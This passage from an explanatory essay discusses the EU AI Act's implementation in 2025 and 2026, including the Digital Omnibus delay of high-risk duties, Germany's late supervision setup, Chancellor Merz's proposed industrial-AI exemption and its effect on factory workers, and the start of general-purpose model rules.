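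The argument about trust is the more ambitious part of the case. Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence told DW that Mistral could gain an advantage through compliance, transparency and control over data and infrastructure. Another expert in the same article wanted less regulation and a government that helps young companies grow by buying new technology early. Both may be right, since a hospital might pay extra for a supplier that follows the rules but also get its software later because of those rules.

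The evidence that regulation builds trust is weaker than the evidence that it imposes costs. Chen, Frey and Presidente measured lost profits, but nobody has produced a comparable figure for customers won through the AI Act, and nobody can until the high-risk duties take effect.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Governments were late in implementing the Act. Every member state had to name the authorities that would supervise it by 2 August 2025. Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explains that Germany missed the deadline because its coalition had collapsed at the end of 2024. The technical standards were also behind schedule. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the law. Until the standards are available, companies have to work out for themselves what "sufficiently representative" training data are.

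On 19 November 2025 the Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties, which had been due in August 2026, until standards and guidance were ready. They would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission also wanted to extend the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

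Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe had warned in May of that year that the turn to deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and undermine the EU's credibility as a rule-maker. Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) called for more investment and for European digital infrastructure. A critique of the Omnibus on the legal site Jean-Monnet-Saar argues that simpler procedures can reduce a company's costs at once, but that weaker safeguards do not directly lead to more innovation, because what Europe lacks is investment and infrastructure. By that reasoning, the delay has some merit, since it spares companies from guessing at standards that don't exist. But it also makes job applicants whom a faulty CV scanner rejects wait longer for the Act's protection.

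Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* on 31 July that further parts of the Act, including rules on marking AI-generated images, would apply from the beginning of August, but that the EU had postponed some important parts.

Opening the Hannover Messe, an industrial fair, in April 2026, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, went beyond calls for a delay and promised to loosen the Act and take industrial AI out of it. Edinger (2026), in *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«*, a report in the left-wing daily junge Welt, calls this a promise to capital. The report says exhibitors were showing programs that predict when a machine needs maintenance, AI agents that organise production, and robots for the assembly line.

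The Act normally places few requirements on a program that predicts when a bearing will wear out, so an exemption for industrial AI would change little there. But AI that keeps a robot from hitting a worker is a safety component, and an agent that assigns shifts based on each worker's behaviour falls under the Act's rules on employment. The exemption would therefore relieve companies most where the Act protects people in the factory. Machine makers can reply that European product safety law already covers the robot and that they have to prove the same thing twice. That is a good argument for merging the two procedures, but it does not apply to the software that assigns shifts.

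Members of Merz's government took different positions on regulation. In May his vice-chancellor, the Social Democrat Lars Klingbeil, called for "sensible regulation" to stop the most powerful people in American technology from dominating Europe, according to Daily Sabah's *Germany urges Europe to take 'offensive' approach on AI regulation* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026) reports that in September Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary for digital affairs, said Europe concentrated too much on regulation and was falling behind the US and China. But he also asked companies to invest more in AI data centres, which would address a shortage of computing power.

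The high-risk duties were postponed, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Schmid had feared a law that burdened European start-ups and spared their American rivals. For now, the Commission can already fine OpenAI, while the main duties for a Munich start-up that sells hiring software do not yet apply.
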